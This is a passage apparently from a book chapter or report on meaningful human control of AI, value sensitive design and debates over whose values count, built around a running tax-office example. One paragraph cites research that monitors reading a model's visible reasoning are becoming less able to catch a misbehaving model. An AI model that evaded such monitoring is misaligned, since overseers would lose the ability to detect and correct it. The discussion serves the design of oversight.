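The tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons, but not necessarily its operator's. A self-driving car, for example, should follow traffic laws but may ignore its driver's interpretation of them. A system under meaningful human control might give an officer less freedom, because it follows the legislature's reasons rather than hers. Somebody has to decide whose reasons count, and people who accept the definition can still disagree about whether a given system meets it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a later restatement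 of the framework, also stresses that tracking is not value neutral.

### Tracing

A drunk driver who causes a crash may have been unable to control the car, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Tracing extends this idea to systems that many people build and run. It requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects.

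Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to pilots, who defer to an automatic collision avoidance system when they have only a split second to react. A pilot should check beforehand that the equipment will let her do what she ought to in an emergency. She can't inspect everything herself, so she relies on engineers and mechanics, who may be responsible if they failed in their duties. Designers owe her a system that she can check without undue difficulty.

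A design for the tax office could pass the tracking test and fail this one. Suppose a contractor builds the model, and in thousands of paired tests its flags change exactly when they should. The contractor's engineers know the model needs complete wage records from employers, which have arrived on time every year so far. They don't feel answerable for the inquiries, because the office opens them. The head of audits signs for every inquiry and accepts the blame for mistakes, but she believes the model reads a return as an experienced inspector would, and nobody has told her that it needs the wage records.

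The model's flags respond to the right reasons, but no single person both understands it and accepts responsibility for it. Taxpayers may notice nothing for years, until a large employer's records go missing and thousands of its staff come under suspicion. The engineers could have predicted this but weren't monitoring the model, and the head of audits, who was, didn't know what to look for. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it. Training the head of audits or making one of the engineers answerable would close the gap, but having more officers click on flags wouldn't.

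As worded, the condition is easy to meet, because one person anywhere in the system's history is enough, even an engineer who understood everything, accepted responsibility and retired five years ago.

### Four properties for designers

Tracking and tracing leave many design questions open, such as who the relevant people are and whether the software itself must recognise moral reasons. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) used the two conditions to derive four properties that are more practical. The group, which included engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, generated ideas together and sorted them into themes. They illustrated the properties with self-driving cars and a hiring system that scores applicants' recorded interviews by facial expression, word choice and tone of voice.

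| Property | What it requires | At the tax office |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | State where the system can work and where it ought to, and keep the AI within both limits | The model scores no returns with foreign income and selects nobody for their nationality |
| Compatible representations | People and AI work from compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits | "High risk" means the same thing in the model's training data and on the officer's screen |
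| Ability and authority to match responsibility | Nobody answers for what they lack the authority or ability to control | Officers who answer for wrong flags have the time and power to reject them |
| Links between the AI's actions and human decisions | People know their responsibility when they decide, and others can later find the decisions behind an outcome | A log shows who set the threshold for a flag and what they knew about its effects |

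The first property extends the car industry's concept of an operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as road types and weather, in which the automation is meant to drive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits to the technical ones. For example, a hammer can be used as a weapon, but it shouldn't be. They concede that moral limits are the hardest to enforce and will stay blurred, since people disagree about them and can't quantify everything that matters. They therefore want people, not the AI, to decide when the system may depart from its domain and whether to use AI for the task at all.

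Representations may not be compatible if a single word is used in different senses. The hiring system learns what competence looks like from videos of current employees and their annual reviews, but an applicant may have a different idea of teamwork or creativity. Suppose the tax office's data scientists trained the model to predict whether a return contains any understatement. It will give high scores to people who often make small mistakes, but an officer who reads "high risk" may think of large sums and open a much harsher inquiry than the score justifies.

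The third property is that ability should be at least as great as authority, and authority at least as great as responsibility. A manager may have the final say over whom to hire but only sign off on the software's recommendations. She has authority on paper but has lost the ability to use it well, and writing "the manager decides" into a procedure can't restore that ability.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the fourth property makes the tracing condition stricter. Organisations would have to log the human decisions about a system's design, deployment and use, and a retired engineer's memory of them would no longer be enough. A values hierarchy can supply part of this record because it ties each requirement to a value.

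All four properties come in degrees. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider them necessary for meaningful human control but not sufficient, and they leave open how much of each is enough. They reached these conclusions by argument and worked examples, without comparing systems that have the properties with systems that lack them. Still, the properties give designers a good list of places to look for problems.

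### Umbrello's two levels of control

In *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control* (2021), the philosopher Steven Umbrello proposes value sensitive design as the way to build such control. He develops the proposal for autonomous weapons and also applies it to smart home devices. Designers would carry out the method's three kinds of investigation with the aim of human control.

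Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, describes two levels of control. At the operational level, military planners decide before a mission where, when and against what a weapon may act. At the design level, engineers build the weapon to meet the tracking and tracing conditions. Umbrello argues that when both levels are considered, "full" autonomy is no longer a problem in itself. A weapon that selects its own target may still be carrying out a plan that people made and understood.

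This argument works only if planners understand what they are launching. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give reasons to doubt that they do. Before deploying an autonomous weapon, a general would have to assess its range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law where it will be used, how well it resists tampering, how well its operators are trained and whether anyone could switch it off in time. They don't think an official procedure is enough to make commanders capable of this. The head of audits has an easier job, but she too could approve a plan without understanding the model it relies on.

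The proposal is more persuasive as advice about where to look for the causes of a system's behaviour. Umbrello (2022), in *The Role of Engineers in Harmonising Human Values for AI Systems Design*, treats value sensitive design as a form of systems engineering, in which designers consider the software, the people and the institutions as one system. A change in one part can affect the others and produce behaviour that nobody planned. Suppose the tax office shortens its review deadlines. Officers accept more flags without reading them, and the next version of the model is trained on those acceptances as if the flags were right. A designer who studied only the software would not discover that the shorter deadlines had caused the problem.

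Umbrello wrote in 2022 that researchers had applied value sensitive design to AI only conceptually. The case for using it to achieve human control therefore rested on argument at that time.

### Bias that nobody designed

Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, explain why value sensitive design is harder to apply to systems that learn than to browsers or office screens. They, too, imagine a tax department, which trains a neural network to flag tax returns for extra scrutiny. A neural network is a model made of connected units whose weights are adjusted during training. The inputs might include the tax owed, exemptions claimed, past suspicions, age, sex and address.

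The designers want freedom from bias, so they remove ethnicity from the inputs, along with postcodes, which could stand in for it. They make sure that the training data represent the population. If the network learns from experienced officials' decisions, they also check whether it has copied the officials' prejudices. Umbrello and van de Poel argue that these steps do not guarantee freedom from bias, because the network may still behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote. They call such bias emergent, because it arises from the learning without anyone intending or foreseeing it, and opaque, because people may not detect it by inspecting the network's weights.

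Bias can emerge as in this invented example. Two towns each have 1,000 taxpayers, and in both towns 10% understate their tax. The model flags 200 returns a year, and officers investigate them all. In the first year, 120 of the flags happen to fall on the northern town and 80 on the southern. Assuming for simplicity that flags fall at random within each town, officers find about 12 cases in the north and 8 in the south. If the model divides the next year's flags in proportion to the cases found, it again sends 60% of them, or 120, to the northern town.

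An honest northerner now has a 12% risk of being flagged (108 of 900 honest taxpayers), compared with 8% for an honest southerner (72 of 900). The gap of four percentage points exceeds the office's limit of two, although people in the two towns behave identically. The office's records seem to justify the gap, since officers find more evasion in the north. With two towns, an analyst could spot the pattern quickly, but in a real network the disadvantaged group might be people who recently moved, rent their homes and claim a particular exemption, and no one would think to count them.

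A learning system can also lose values that its designers built in, which Umbrello and van de Poel call "disembodying" those values. The tax model might meet the two-point limit at launch and break it after its second retraining, even though the written requirements haven't changed.

Umbrello and van de Poel don't consider these problems hopeless. The tax department could train the network to select fairly as well as to find fraud. But it would then have to measure fairness, so somebody must hold the nationality data that the model and the officers are not allowed to see. Umbrello and van de Poel also propose three changes to the method as a whole.

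### Norms written for AI

The first change fills the middle level of the values hierarchy with norms made for AI. Umbrello and van de Poel use seven principles that Luciano Floridi, Josh Cowls and colleagues drew up for projects that use AI for social good. One principle is that designers should state requirements that a test could show to be unmet, and release the system in small steps. The others require safeguards against people who manipulate the inputs, interventions and explanations that suit the people who receive them, privacy and consent, fairness in the data, and AI that interprets things in ways people can recognise.

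The fairness principle tells designers to remove irrelevant variables and their proxies, which value sensitive design would have recommended anyway. Releasing a model in small steps does more to address emergent bias, because an office that tries it in one district for a year may discover the problem while it affects hundreds of people instead of millions. Requiring explanations addresses opacity and sometimes means that designers shouldn't use a certain technique at all.

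This moves some of the work of oversight from the officer to the people who choose the model. An officer can't judge the reasons for a flag if the network can't supply any, however carefully the office designs her screen. The office may have to accept a less accurate model whose reasons she can check. The principle about manipulation also gives overseers something to watch for. If accountants learn which deductions trigger a flag and advise their clients to stay just below the limit, flags will fall while evasion continues.

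### Values to promote and values to respect

Umbrello and van de Poel separate the values that a design should promote from those it should respect, because a system can respect privacy and avoid discrimination yet be of no use. They take the values to promote, such as good health, from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and the values to respect from a European expert group's list: human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Designers add a third set from the context, especially from stakeholders.

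Values to promote usually become criteria that a design should meet as far as possible, and values to respect become limits that it must not break. This matches the distinction between goals and ethical constraints in the tax office's hierarchy, and it gives the team a starting point for sorting requirements into the two groups. It also means that overseers, besides stopping harmful flags, have to check whether the system is doing the good that justified it. For the tax office, this includes checking how much evasion the system misses.

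Umbrello and van de Poel apply the scheme to Corona Datenspende, an app through which Germans could donate health data from their phones and watches during the COVID-19 pandemic. The value to promote was public health, and the values to respect included preventing harm, which led to privacy requirements. The context also raised a less obvious risk that an employer or a transport company might demand use of the app, even though the government said it was voluntary, and that people might then switch off their phones to hide their contacts.

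The example shows that the scheme can reveal problems that a list of general values would miss. But Umbrello and van de Poel applied the scheme after the app was released, so they could not show that it leads to a better design. They also warn that an organisation might advertise its contribution to a development goal to draw attention away from a system that violates basic ethical principles.

### Monitoring for as long as the system runs

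Value sensitive design already includes prototypes and field tests. Umbrello and van de Poel extend this testing to the whole life of an AI system. They recommend a series of trials of increasing size, as with new drugs, and continued monitoring after release. When monitoring reveals an unintended effect or a neglected value, the team redesigns the system.

Oversight then becomes part of the design process, with the overseers' findings as input. The analyst who compares flag rates between the two towns would need the right to reopen the specification as well as file a report. She would also need data that the model didn't select. If officers investigated a few hundred returns chosen at random each year, she could see that evasion was equally common in both towns.

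Some offices may use a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and have an AI overseer read that reasoning for signs of trouble. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A design that relies on visible reasoning may therefore lose its main safeguard when the office upgrades the model, so it needs other checks, such as logs of what the model did and regular tests with planted errors.

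### Is control too vague to design for?

Critics have called meaningful human control ill-defined. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also list the complaints that it ignores the setting in which people operate a system and gives designers no concrete guidance. *What is meaningful human control anyway*, from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, calls current discussions abstract and theoretical. It proposes identifying the actions and protocols that count as control at each stage of a weapon's life, from development through operational planning to the attack. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in the concept so that designers can apply it more easily.

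In *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini defend the concept of meaningful human control because it lets negotiators bargain over what kinds and levels of control people ought to have. Otherwise, negotiators would have to draw a precise line between automated and autonomous weapons, which they have struggled to do.

The charge of vagueness is fair against the phrase alone but weaker against the four properties, since the tax office could write requirements for each of them. It is still unsettled how much is enough. An officer might need two minutes for each flag or twenty, and the number can't be derived from the concept. Privacy and fairness have the same limitation, and designers manage to work with them.

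### When nobody can intervene in time

A missile defence system may have to fire before anyone can assess the target. It seems odd to say people control the shot in that case. Oversight may be the better concept, because it also covers the rules people set beforehand and the review they carry out afterwards. Ilse Verdiesen, for example, built a framework for autonomous weapons around oversight.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people can have control in the moral sense over a system's actions without being close to them in time or space. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a person must approve each attack shortly before it happens. Others think that commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can come earlier, but doubt that present procedures and training are good enough.

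Part of this dispute is about words, since both sides want rules before the event and accountability after it. But using "control" broadly is still dangerous in practice, because an organisation can claim to control a system that nobody can stop. Designers can reduce the danger by stating the last moment when someone can change the outcome, and who that person is. If the tax office's system sent penalty notices within a second of a flag, the officer on duty could not be responsible for preventing them. The people who approved the automatic notices would be responsible, and the office would need a quick way to cancel the wrong ones.

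### Control in the service of bad ends

Suppose a minister orders the tax office to scrutinize opposition donors more closely. The engineers carry out the order exactly and log every decision. The minister understands what the model does and knows that others would condemn it. This system is an abuse of power even though people are firmly in control of it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can have control over a system and still use it unethically. In their example, a commander carries out an unlawful attack, knowingly using a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. They hold that the weapon meets both conditions for human control, because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad, and its conduct traces back to the commander. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues likewise say that control doesn't prevent people from running a system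 unethically, and that designers must pursue control alongside other aims, such as human rights and environmental sustainability.

Control does make it harder for the culprit to blame the machine, and a court could use the log to identify the minister. But the commander example is hard to reconcile with the definition of tracking, which requires a response to the *relevant* moral reasons. The tax office system meets that requirement if the relevant reasons are the minister's, but not if they are the taxpayers' or those behind the law on equal treatment. The two conditions don't determine which reasons are relevant, so the designers need some other argument for whose reasons the system should follow.

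## Arguments over whose values should count

If a minister wants the tax office to pursue opposition donors, the minister and the donors will disagree about which reasons the office's AI system should follow. Most people would side with the donors, but the system's designers must be able to say why. They might answer that some values hold for everyone, regardless of country or rank. The founders of value sensitive design took a similar position, which critics have often attacked.

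### Universal values

Friedman and colleagues claim that people everywhere hold certain values, although these values can take very different forms across cultures and periods. Inuit families living in an igloo, for example, have no separate rooms, but they follow conventions that give them some privacy. Whether a value looks universal depends partly on how specifically it is described. Cultures look much more alike if privacy means having some control over what others see and know than if it means closing the bedroom door. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to work with both specific and general descriptions. They don't claim that all values are universal, since some clearly belong to particular cultures.

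They describe this as an empirical rather than philosophical claim, supported by psychological and anthropological data. If so, some possible findings must count against it. The clearest would be the discovery of a society that has no conventions limiting what others may see or know about its members, and whose members don't mind. A harder case is a society in which families decide what outsiders may know and individuals have no say. Friedman and colleagues define privacy in their list as an individual's claim to determine what others learn about him or her. This society lacks privacy by that definition, but has plenty by a looser one.

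Researchers therefore have to fix the definition before they look at the data. If they can loosen it whenever a counterexample turns up, nothing can refute the claim. A very loose definition also gives designers little guidance. The tax office would learn that taxpayers everywhere want to keep something from somebody, but it still wouldn't know whether to show officers the taxpayers' medical receipts.

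Saab (2008), in *An Ethnorelative Framework for Information System Design*, argued that privacy and autonomy belong to individualist cultures, whereas collectivist cultures value group cohesion, but said this view needed further testing. Even a well-tested version might not refute the founders of value sensitive design, because people can rank cohesion above privacy and still care about privacy. It would refute them only if it showed that some culture gave privacy no weight at all.

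The founders of value sensitive design have changed their position on whether any values are universal. According to Cociancig and Heuer's *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they were vaguely open to universal values in the early 2000s and later became certain that some values are universal, but Friedman and Hendry's 2019 book offers no "definitive answer". Friedman and Kahn had already accepted in 2003 that cultures differ over values such as cooperation and competition. They warned that a system built around such a value may suit only one culture unless designers make it adaptable.

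Friedman makes a different claim in a short guide for practitioners, where she calls the approach principled because it holds that values such as human dignity, justice and human rights have moral standing whether or not a particular group upholds them. For example, a group that believes in slavery and practises it does not make slavery acceptable. Anthropologists could not confirm or refute this, because it is a claim about what is right. A value could be mistaken even if everyone held it, or correct even if many people rejected it. So even overwhelming evidence that all societies care about privacy would show the tax office only that people will mind if it ignores their privacy, not whether ignoring it would wrong them.

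### Speaking for other people

Alan Borning co-wrote the founders' statement about universal values and later co-wrote one of the main objections to it. In *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design*, Borning and Muller (2012) warn that people who believe in universal values have sometimes come to see their own group as the keeper of those values, which it must impose on others. They think evidence doesn't remove this danger, because people have also defended abuses of the powerless on supposedly scientific grounds. They also suspect that the universal stance has discouraged researchers from using the method. They propose that value sensitive design take no official position on whether values are universal, and that researchers adopt and defend their own position for each project.

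This history is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that there are no universal values, since people have misused true beliefs as well as false ones. Even if the official position is dropped, the tax office's designers still have to decide whether the ban on flagging people for their nationality is a local preference or something more.

Borning and Muller's advice about voice is easier to follow. They complain that researchers too often write as an anonymous "we", so readers can't tell whose judgement a claim reflects. They want researchers to disclose their backgrounds, point out where their values differ from the participants', and quote participants directly, because a paraphrase may introduce the researcher's own views. Designers who consult a list of values should also know who drew it up, in this case Western, upper-middle-class academics. A report from the tax office might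 disclose that four data scientists, none of whom had ever faced a tax inquiry, wrote its definition of fairness. This would give readers an idea of what to check, though it wouldn't make the definition wrong.

### Discovering values before consulting a list

Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche (2009), in *Values as Lived Experience*, object to designers consulting a list of values before meeting stakeholders. They argue that the founders' list, which then had twelve entries, reflects what researchers in the field had already studied. They say it favors those values over the ones stakeholders hold, and that designers who have read it may miss values it leaves out. They would rather start by discovering values through fieldwork, and recommend photo elicitation interviews, in which participants discuss photographs and can steer the conversation.

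Suppose the tax office asks people who have been through an inquiry to bring pictures, and one woman brings a picture of her letterbox. The office's envelope had stuck out of it for a whole day, and her neighbours saw the stamp. Shame before the neighbours is not among the thirteen values on value sensitive design's list. A designer using the list might classify her concern as privacy and encrypt her records, although she wanted the office to use a plain envelope.

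Pommeranz and colleagues (2011) compared photo elicitation interviews with a standard values questionnaire and with an exercise in which people tagged photographs. The interviews produced fuller descriptions, tied to particular situations, but didn't show how people's values affect their decisions and trade-offs. This is a serious gap when designing oversight, because so many oversight decisions are trade-offs.

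Borning and Muller partly defend lists of values. A team with little time for fieldwork can use a list to build on earlier research, and the list may help it notice something it would have overlooked. For example, taxpayers are unlikely to ask for an audit log if they have never heard of one.

Designers rarely report using the list as a first draft and correcting it in the field, though doing so would settle most of the argument. Of the 37 studies of AI systems that Cociancig and Heuer reviewed, 34 included a conceptual investigation, and researchers who identified values at that stage mostly took them from the literature. Only one study reported repeating any phase of the design. This supports Le Dantec and colleagues, because a list does the most harm when nobody corrects it.

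### From what people value to what is right

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits raised objections to value sensitive design that even thorough fieldwork would not answer. In *What Values in Design?* (2011), she argued that the method gives designers no clear way to identify stakeholders and does not make clear how their surveys and interviews should inform their conceptual analysis. She also argued that designers using it cannot tell genuine moral values from preferences and whims, so they may assume that what people value is right.

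Yetim (2011), in *Bringing Discourse Ethics to Value Sensitive Design*, raises the same problem with identifying stakeholders that the for-profit prison owner illustrated. He recommends a set of questions by Werner Ulrich about the sources of a project's motivation, power, knowledge and legitimacy. Designers answer each question twice, first for how things are and then for how they ought to be. Asked whose interests the tax model serves, they might answer that it serves managers with case targets and ought to serve everyone who depends on public services. Designers can compare the two answers to see whom they have neglected, but they still need a moral view to say how things ought to be.

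The complaint about obscure links is fair in some cases. The link was clear when the cookie team added minimal distraction to its definition of informed consent, because numb users were not giving informed consent by the team's own standard. But if taxpayers told the office that they didn't care about having a right of appeal, the designers could either drop the right or conclude that these taxpayers had never needed it, and the method has no rule for deciding which.

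The slide from fact to value is easiest to see as an explicit inference:

1. Most taxpayers in the survey want the office to keep tax records secret.
2. Therefore, the office ought to keep tax records secret.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the further premise that the office ought to do whatever most taxpayers in the survey want. Under that premise, the office would also have to give immigrants extra scrutiny if most of those taxpayers wanted it. Anyone who denies that the office would have that obligation has to reject the premise.

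A narrower premise would be that a public office should respect people's wishes about their own records unless it has a strong reason not to. This premise is plausible, and it makes the survey useful, because the office can't respect wishes it doesn't know about. But the premise needs a moral or political argument, which no survey can provide. So the charge exposes a gap in the reasoning, which designers can fill by writing down the premise and defending it.

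Inferring what people ought to value from what they do value conflicts with David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. Critics often call this inference the naturalistic fallacy, although G. E. Moore used that name for the mistake of defining "good" in terms of natural facts. Friedman and colleagues accept Hume's point. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, which concerns assistive technology for older adults, nevertheless finds value sensitive design poorly equipped to tell defensible values from user preferences, because it relies on stakeholders to identify the values.

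Under the test proposed in *Value-sensitive design and global digital health*, moral values override other values, while non-moral ones, such as cost and user satisfaction, are only factors in a trade-off. This resembles the distinction between constraints and goals, but it doesn't help designers who don't yet know which values are moral. Officers may insist that their discretion comes first, and taxpayers that their privacy does. Some moral values also fail the test. Sparing honest people a needless inquiry is surely a moral concern, but the office trades it off against unpaid tax whenever it adjusts the threshold.

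### The case for a declared theory, and a dilemma

Several critics conclude that designers should commit to an ethical theory and state which one. Albrechtslund (2007) argued in *Ethics and Technology Design* that without such a theory, value sensitive design is a neutral tool that could serve even Nazi values. Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, recommend a mid-level theory, which uses principles like avoiding harm and respecting people's choices but leaves open what ultimately makes an act right. According to *Bridging the Theory-Practice Gap*, they favour this level because people who disagree about the highest principles can often agree on mid-level ones, and because these are specific enough to guide action in concrete cases.

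The choice of ethical theory can change a design. Suppose the tax office has to choose between two thresholds for flagging taxpayers. The lower one recovers 40 million euros a year and puts 500 honest taxpayers through an inquiry, while the higher one recovers 30 million and puts 100 through. If each recovered euro does a euro's worth of good, a utilitarian would prefer the lower threshold as long as the harm to each of the 400 additional people is equivalent to less than 25,000 euros. Someone who thinks the state may not burden innocent people merely to raise revenue could prefer the higher threshold however small the harm.

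If the designers adopt either view, they impose it on taxpayers who reject it. If they adopt no theory, they can say that revenue and fair treatment both matter but have no basis for saying which matters more here. In slides that the Dutch professional association KNVI published, Van de Poel says that stakeholders' values are not enough, because stakeholders disagree and may overlook values that matter. He adds that moral theories don't settle the disagreement, because they conflict too and nobody has shown which is right.

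The dilemma does not affect every decision. If a better model could recover 40 million euros while troubling only 100 people, both views would favour it. Declaring a theory also has an advantage over declaring none, because critics can at least dispute it. Designers who declare no theory still impose a ranking when they set a threshold, and taxpayers can't tell what that ranking is based on.

### The capability approach and other declared theories

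*Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* lists three faults in value sensitive design. Designers hide their own voice and so claim moral authority they haven't earned, they follow stakeholders' values without asking whether people ought to hold them, and they can't justify their trade-offs. The paper proposes fixing these faults with the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed. This approach judges an arrangement by what people are actually able to do and be, which may differ from what their formal rights suggest.

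Two taxpayers may have the same right of appeal even though one of them can't read the letter that explains it. A designer who asks what each person is able to do would find this problem quickly, while a survey of values might never reveal it.

The approach helps less with trade-offs. Lowering the threshold for flags raises money for clinics, which protect some people's health, but it exposes others to inquiries that could ruin a small business. People could therefore lose capabilities whether the threshold is high or low. Nussbaum's version sets a minimum for each central capability and rules out designs that push anyone below one, but it doesn't tell designers how to make trade-offs above the minimums. Nussbaum also drew up the list of capabilities, so Le Dantec and colleagues could raise the same objection to it as to the founders' list.

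Other designers have chosen other theories. Chatterjee and colleagues based collaboration software on a theory of duties. For healthcare robots, Van Wynsberghe used care ethics, with its elements of attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. She also asks designers to adapt the robot to the place, the task and the people involved. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* argues that her work assumes a moral framework and enough attention to context will resolve any conflict. They might not resolve one at the tax office, where an officer who is attentive to a struggling shopkeeper will want to drop the inquiry but is also responsible to the people whose taxes make up the difference.

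### Fair deliberation

Discourse ethics, which the philosopher Jürgen Habermas helped to develop, replaces the list of values with a procedure. Under this theory, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free and reasoned discussion. Yetim thinks the theory suits value sensitive design particularly well, because designers can apply it to the design process as well as to the product. The UrbanSim team drew on discourse ethics to make its simulation legitimate, but Yetim thinks it did too little to make its own design process legitimate. The software could adapt to new concerns but gave people no tool for raising them.

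Yetim concedes that no team can bring everyone into one discussion and that people's interpretations change over time. He therefore wants systems to include tools that let people discuss breakdowns while the system is in use. The tax office's appeal route could be such a tool if taxpayers could contest a rule as well as a result. A musician could argue that the model treats irregular income as suspicious for no good reason, and the office would have to answer her.

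Deliberation answers the is-ought objection better than a survey does because people must give reasons and may change their minds. But it also rests on moral premises, including that everyone affected has equal standing. Someone who believes that elders or officials should settle such matters does not share these premises. Officers, unlike most taxpayers, argue about tax rules for a living, so an open discussion may unintentionally favour the officers. Participants may also still disagree about the threshold when time runs out.

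### Overlapping consensus

People can sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The political philosopher John Rawls called it an "overlapping consensus" when people with different moral and religious outlooks support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. A Kantian may oppose flagging people for their nationality because it fails to respect them as individuals, a utilitarian because it frightens immigrants away from public services, and someone who starts from Ubuntu because it damages the relationships a community depends on.

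People who use mid-level principles, or official lists such as the European expert group's, rely on the same hope. Van de Poel grants in his slides that an authoritative source may reflect a legitimate consensus in society, but warns that its authority doesn't make its values right and that they may be too general for a particular application.

The tax office has already run into this second difficulty with fairness, which can mean that honest taxpayers face an equal risk of being flagged or that flags are equally reliable. Designers would do better to seek agreement on specific requirements that a programmer can implement, such as hiding nationality from the officer, though people will agree on fewer of these than on general terms like "fairness".

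### Voting, and why it may give no ranking

When people still disagree, they can vote. Suppose the tax office can afford one improvement this year. An officer, a manager and a taxpayer rank three options: clearer explanations of flags, faster appeals, and tighter limits on what officers can see.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Explanations | Appeals | Privacy limits |
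| Manager | Appeals | Privacy limits | Explanations |
| Taxpayer | Privacy limits | Explanations | Appeals |

With the votes of the officer and the taxpayer, explanations beat appeals two to one. Appeals beat privacy limits with the votes of the officer and the manager, and privacy limits beat explanations with the votes of the manager and the taxpayer. Every option loses to another, so majority voting produces no consistent ranking, even though each voter has one.

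Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the winner. If the chair first puts appeals against privacy limits, appeals win that vote and then lose to explanations. If she starts with explanations against appeals, privacy limits win in the end. If she starts with privacy limits against explanations, appeals win.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. If three people rank three options at random, a cycle occurs in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%. Designers still can't count on avoiding one, and a better rule won't remove the problem entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting three modest conditions: it must respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options only by how people rank those two,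 and not simply copy one person's ranking.

Approval counts avoid cycles because they use whether each person finds an option acceptable, not how each person ranks the options. The office's panel of 40 worked similarly when its members could strongly reject a design. The outcome then depends on how good an option must be for each person to approve it. If all three voters approve only their first choice, the options tie. If the officer also approves faster appeals, appeals win, although nobody's ranking has changed. Organisers who let the public vote on an AI model's rules also have to choose between these kinds of voting methods.

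A clear majority wouldn't establish what ought to be done either. If nine in ten taxpayers voted for extra scrutiny of immigrants, the policy would still be unjust.

### Local and plural alignment

All these proposals aim at one set of values for everyone a system affects. Some researchers have recently questioned that aim in work on alignment, the techniques by which developers steer a model towards certain values. Alignment matters to a tax office that uses an AI overseer, because the developer chose the model's values before the office began using it.

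Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, argue that current techniques mostly reproduce the preferences of a narrow group and so concentrate power in institutions that already have it. They point out that OpenAI's researchers admitted, in an early paper on training models with human feedback, that nobody can align a system with everyone's preferences at once. Peter and Devlin want developers to align a model for a specific use, involve the people concerned, and leave room for conflicting views. They criticise projects that gather many people's views and then vote on them or harmonise them into a single set of principles, because this leaves little room for disagreement.

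Their two examples are a chatbot that advises voters and a character in a video game. Pluralism fits both fairly well, since a chatbot can present several positions and players can choose different games. It fits the tax office less well, because the office can't apply one standard of fairness to taxpayers who favour equal risk and another to those who favour equally reliable flags. The same law covers them all, and investigators' time is limited. The office needs a single rule even if people never agree on one, but it could publish the main objections alongside the rule so that later reviewers can consider them.

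Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial Alignment*, tried local alignment with a Nordic online encyclopedia that was developing an interface based on a language model. They treat alignment as design work, in which people deliberate over several possible solutions. They reject the idea that developers can "source" values from a population, aggregate them and treat the result as the truth about what people value. In the first of two workshops, the encyclopedia's editors explored what AI might mean for their work. For the second, they assessed passages a model had written, first alone and then together. The workshops produced a written "editorial standard" for the model's output, which the editors can keep revising.

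Real passages were important because, according to Enni and colleagues, professionals asked about their standards in the abstract tend to answer with official policy or personal rationalisations. The same is probably true of tax officers, so the office could have them argue over fifty real flags before it writes rules for an AI overseer.

The encyclopedia's workshops are good evidence that a small professional community can put its working values into writing, but not that those values are the right ones. The workshops were also for editors, not readers. Officers who distrust the self-employed could write that distrust into their standard in the same way, and the participatory process would give it extra authority.

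### Constraints that should not vary with the place

Local participation can fail the people who most need protection. If a town's officers, managers and most of its taxpayers want closer scrutiny of immigrants, a process that faithfully follows local values will deliver it, unless the immigrants can appeal to a rule the town can't change. This is the best argument for keeping some constraints, such as human rights, the same everywhere. Friedman uses the example of slavery to make the same point, that a community's approval can't justify what it does to the people it excludes.

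Borning and Muller's warning still applies, because outsiders who claim to bring universal rights may also bring their own customs. Designers can reduce this risk by fixing what a constraint protects and letting its form vary. For example, nobody should be penalized before getting a chance to answer the accusation, but people in one country might answer by letter, while people in another might appear in person with a relative who speaks for them. The founders' distinction between abstract values and concrete forms is useful here, but it now supports a moral claim and so needs moral reasons.

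Such reasons may be easier to find than a complete theory. People can defend the right to answer an accusation as part of a capability minimum, as a norm that everyone could accept in a fair discussion, or, on utilitarian grounds, as a way to prevent mistakes. They can therefore rely on it as a constraint without first settling the dispute between theories.

Constraints of this kind leave most of the office's decisions open. Human rights do not determine whether it should choose a threshold that subjects 100 honest taxpayers to inquiries or one that subjects 500. A legislature can reasonably make that choice locally, as long as the people who face the inquiries have a real say.

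The difficult cases arise when people disagree about whether something is a constraint at all. One country might publish everyone's tax bill for the sake of openness, while its neighbour considers this a violation of privacy. If privacy in tax matters is a human right, the first country wrongs its citizens every year, but if it is only a local preference, people in the second country have no grounds to complain when a new government puts their tax bills online.

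## Design projects that applied the method to oversight

In her doctoral thesis, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Ilse Verdiesen (2024) sought to design oversight for weapons about which soldiers, campaigners and engineers deeply disagree. She did the research at Delft University of Technology with the support of the Royal Netherlands Army. She worked through value sensitive design's conceptual, empirical and technical investigations in turn, so her thesis is useful for seeing whether the three inform one another, as they did in the project on browser cookies.

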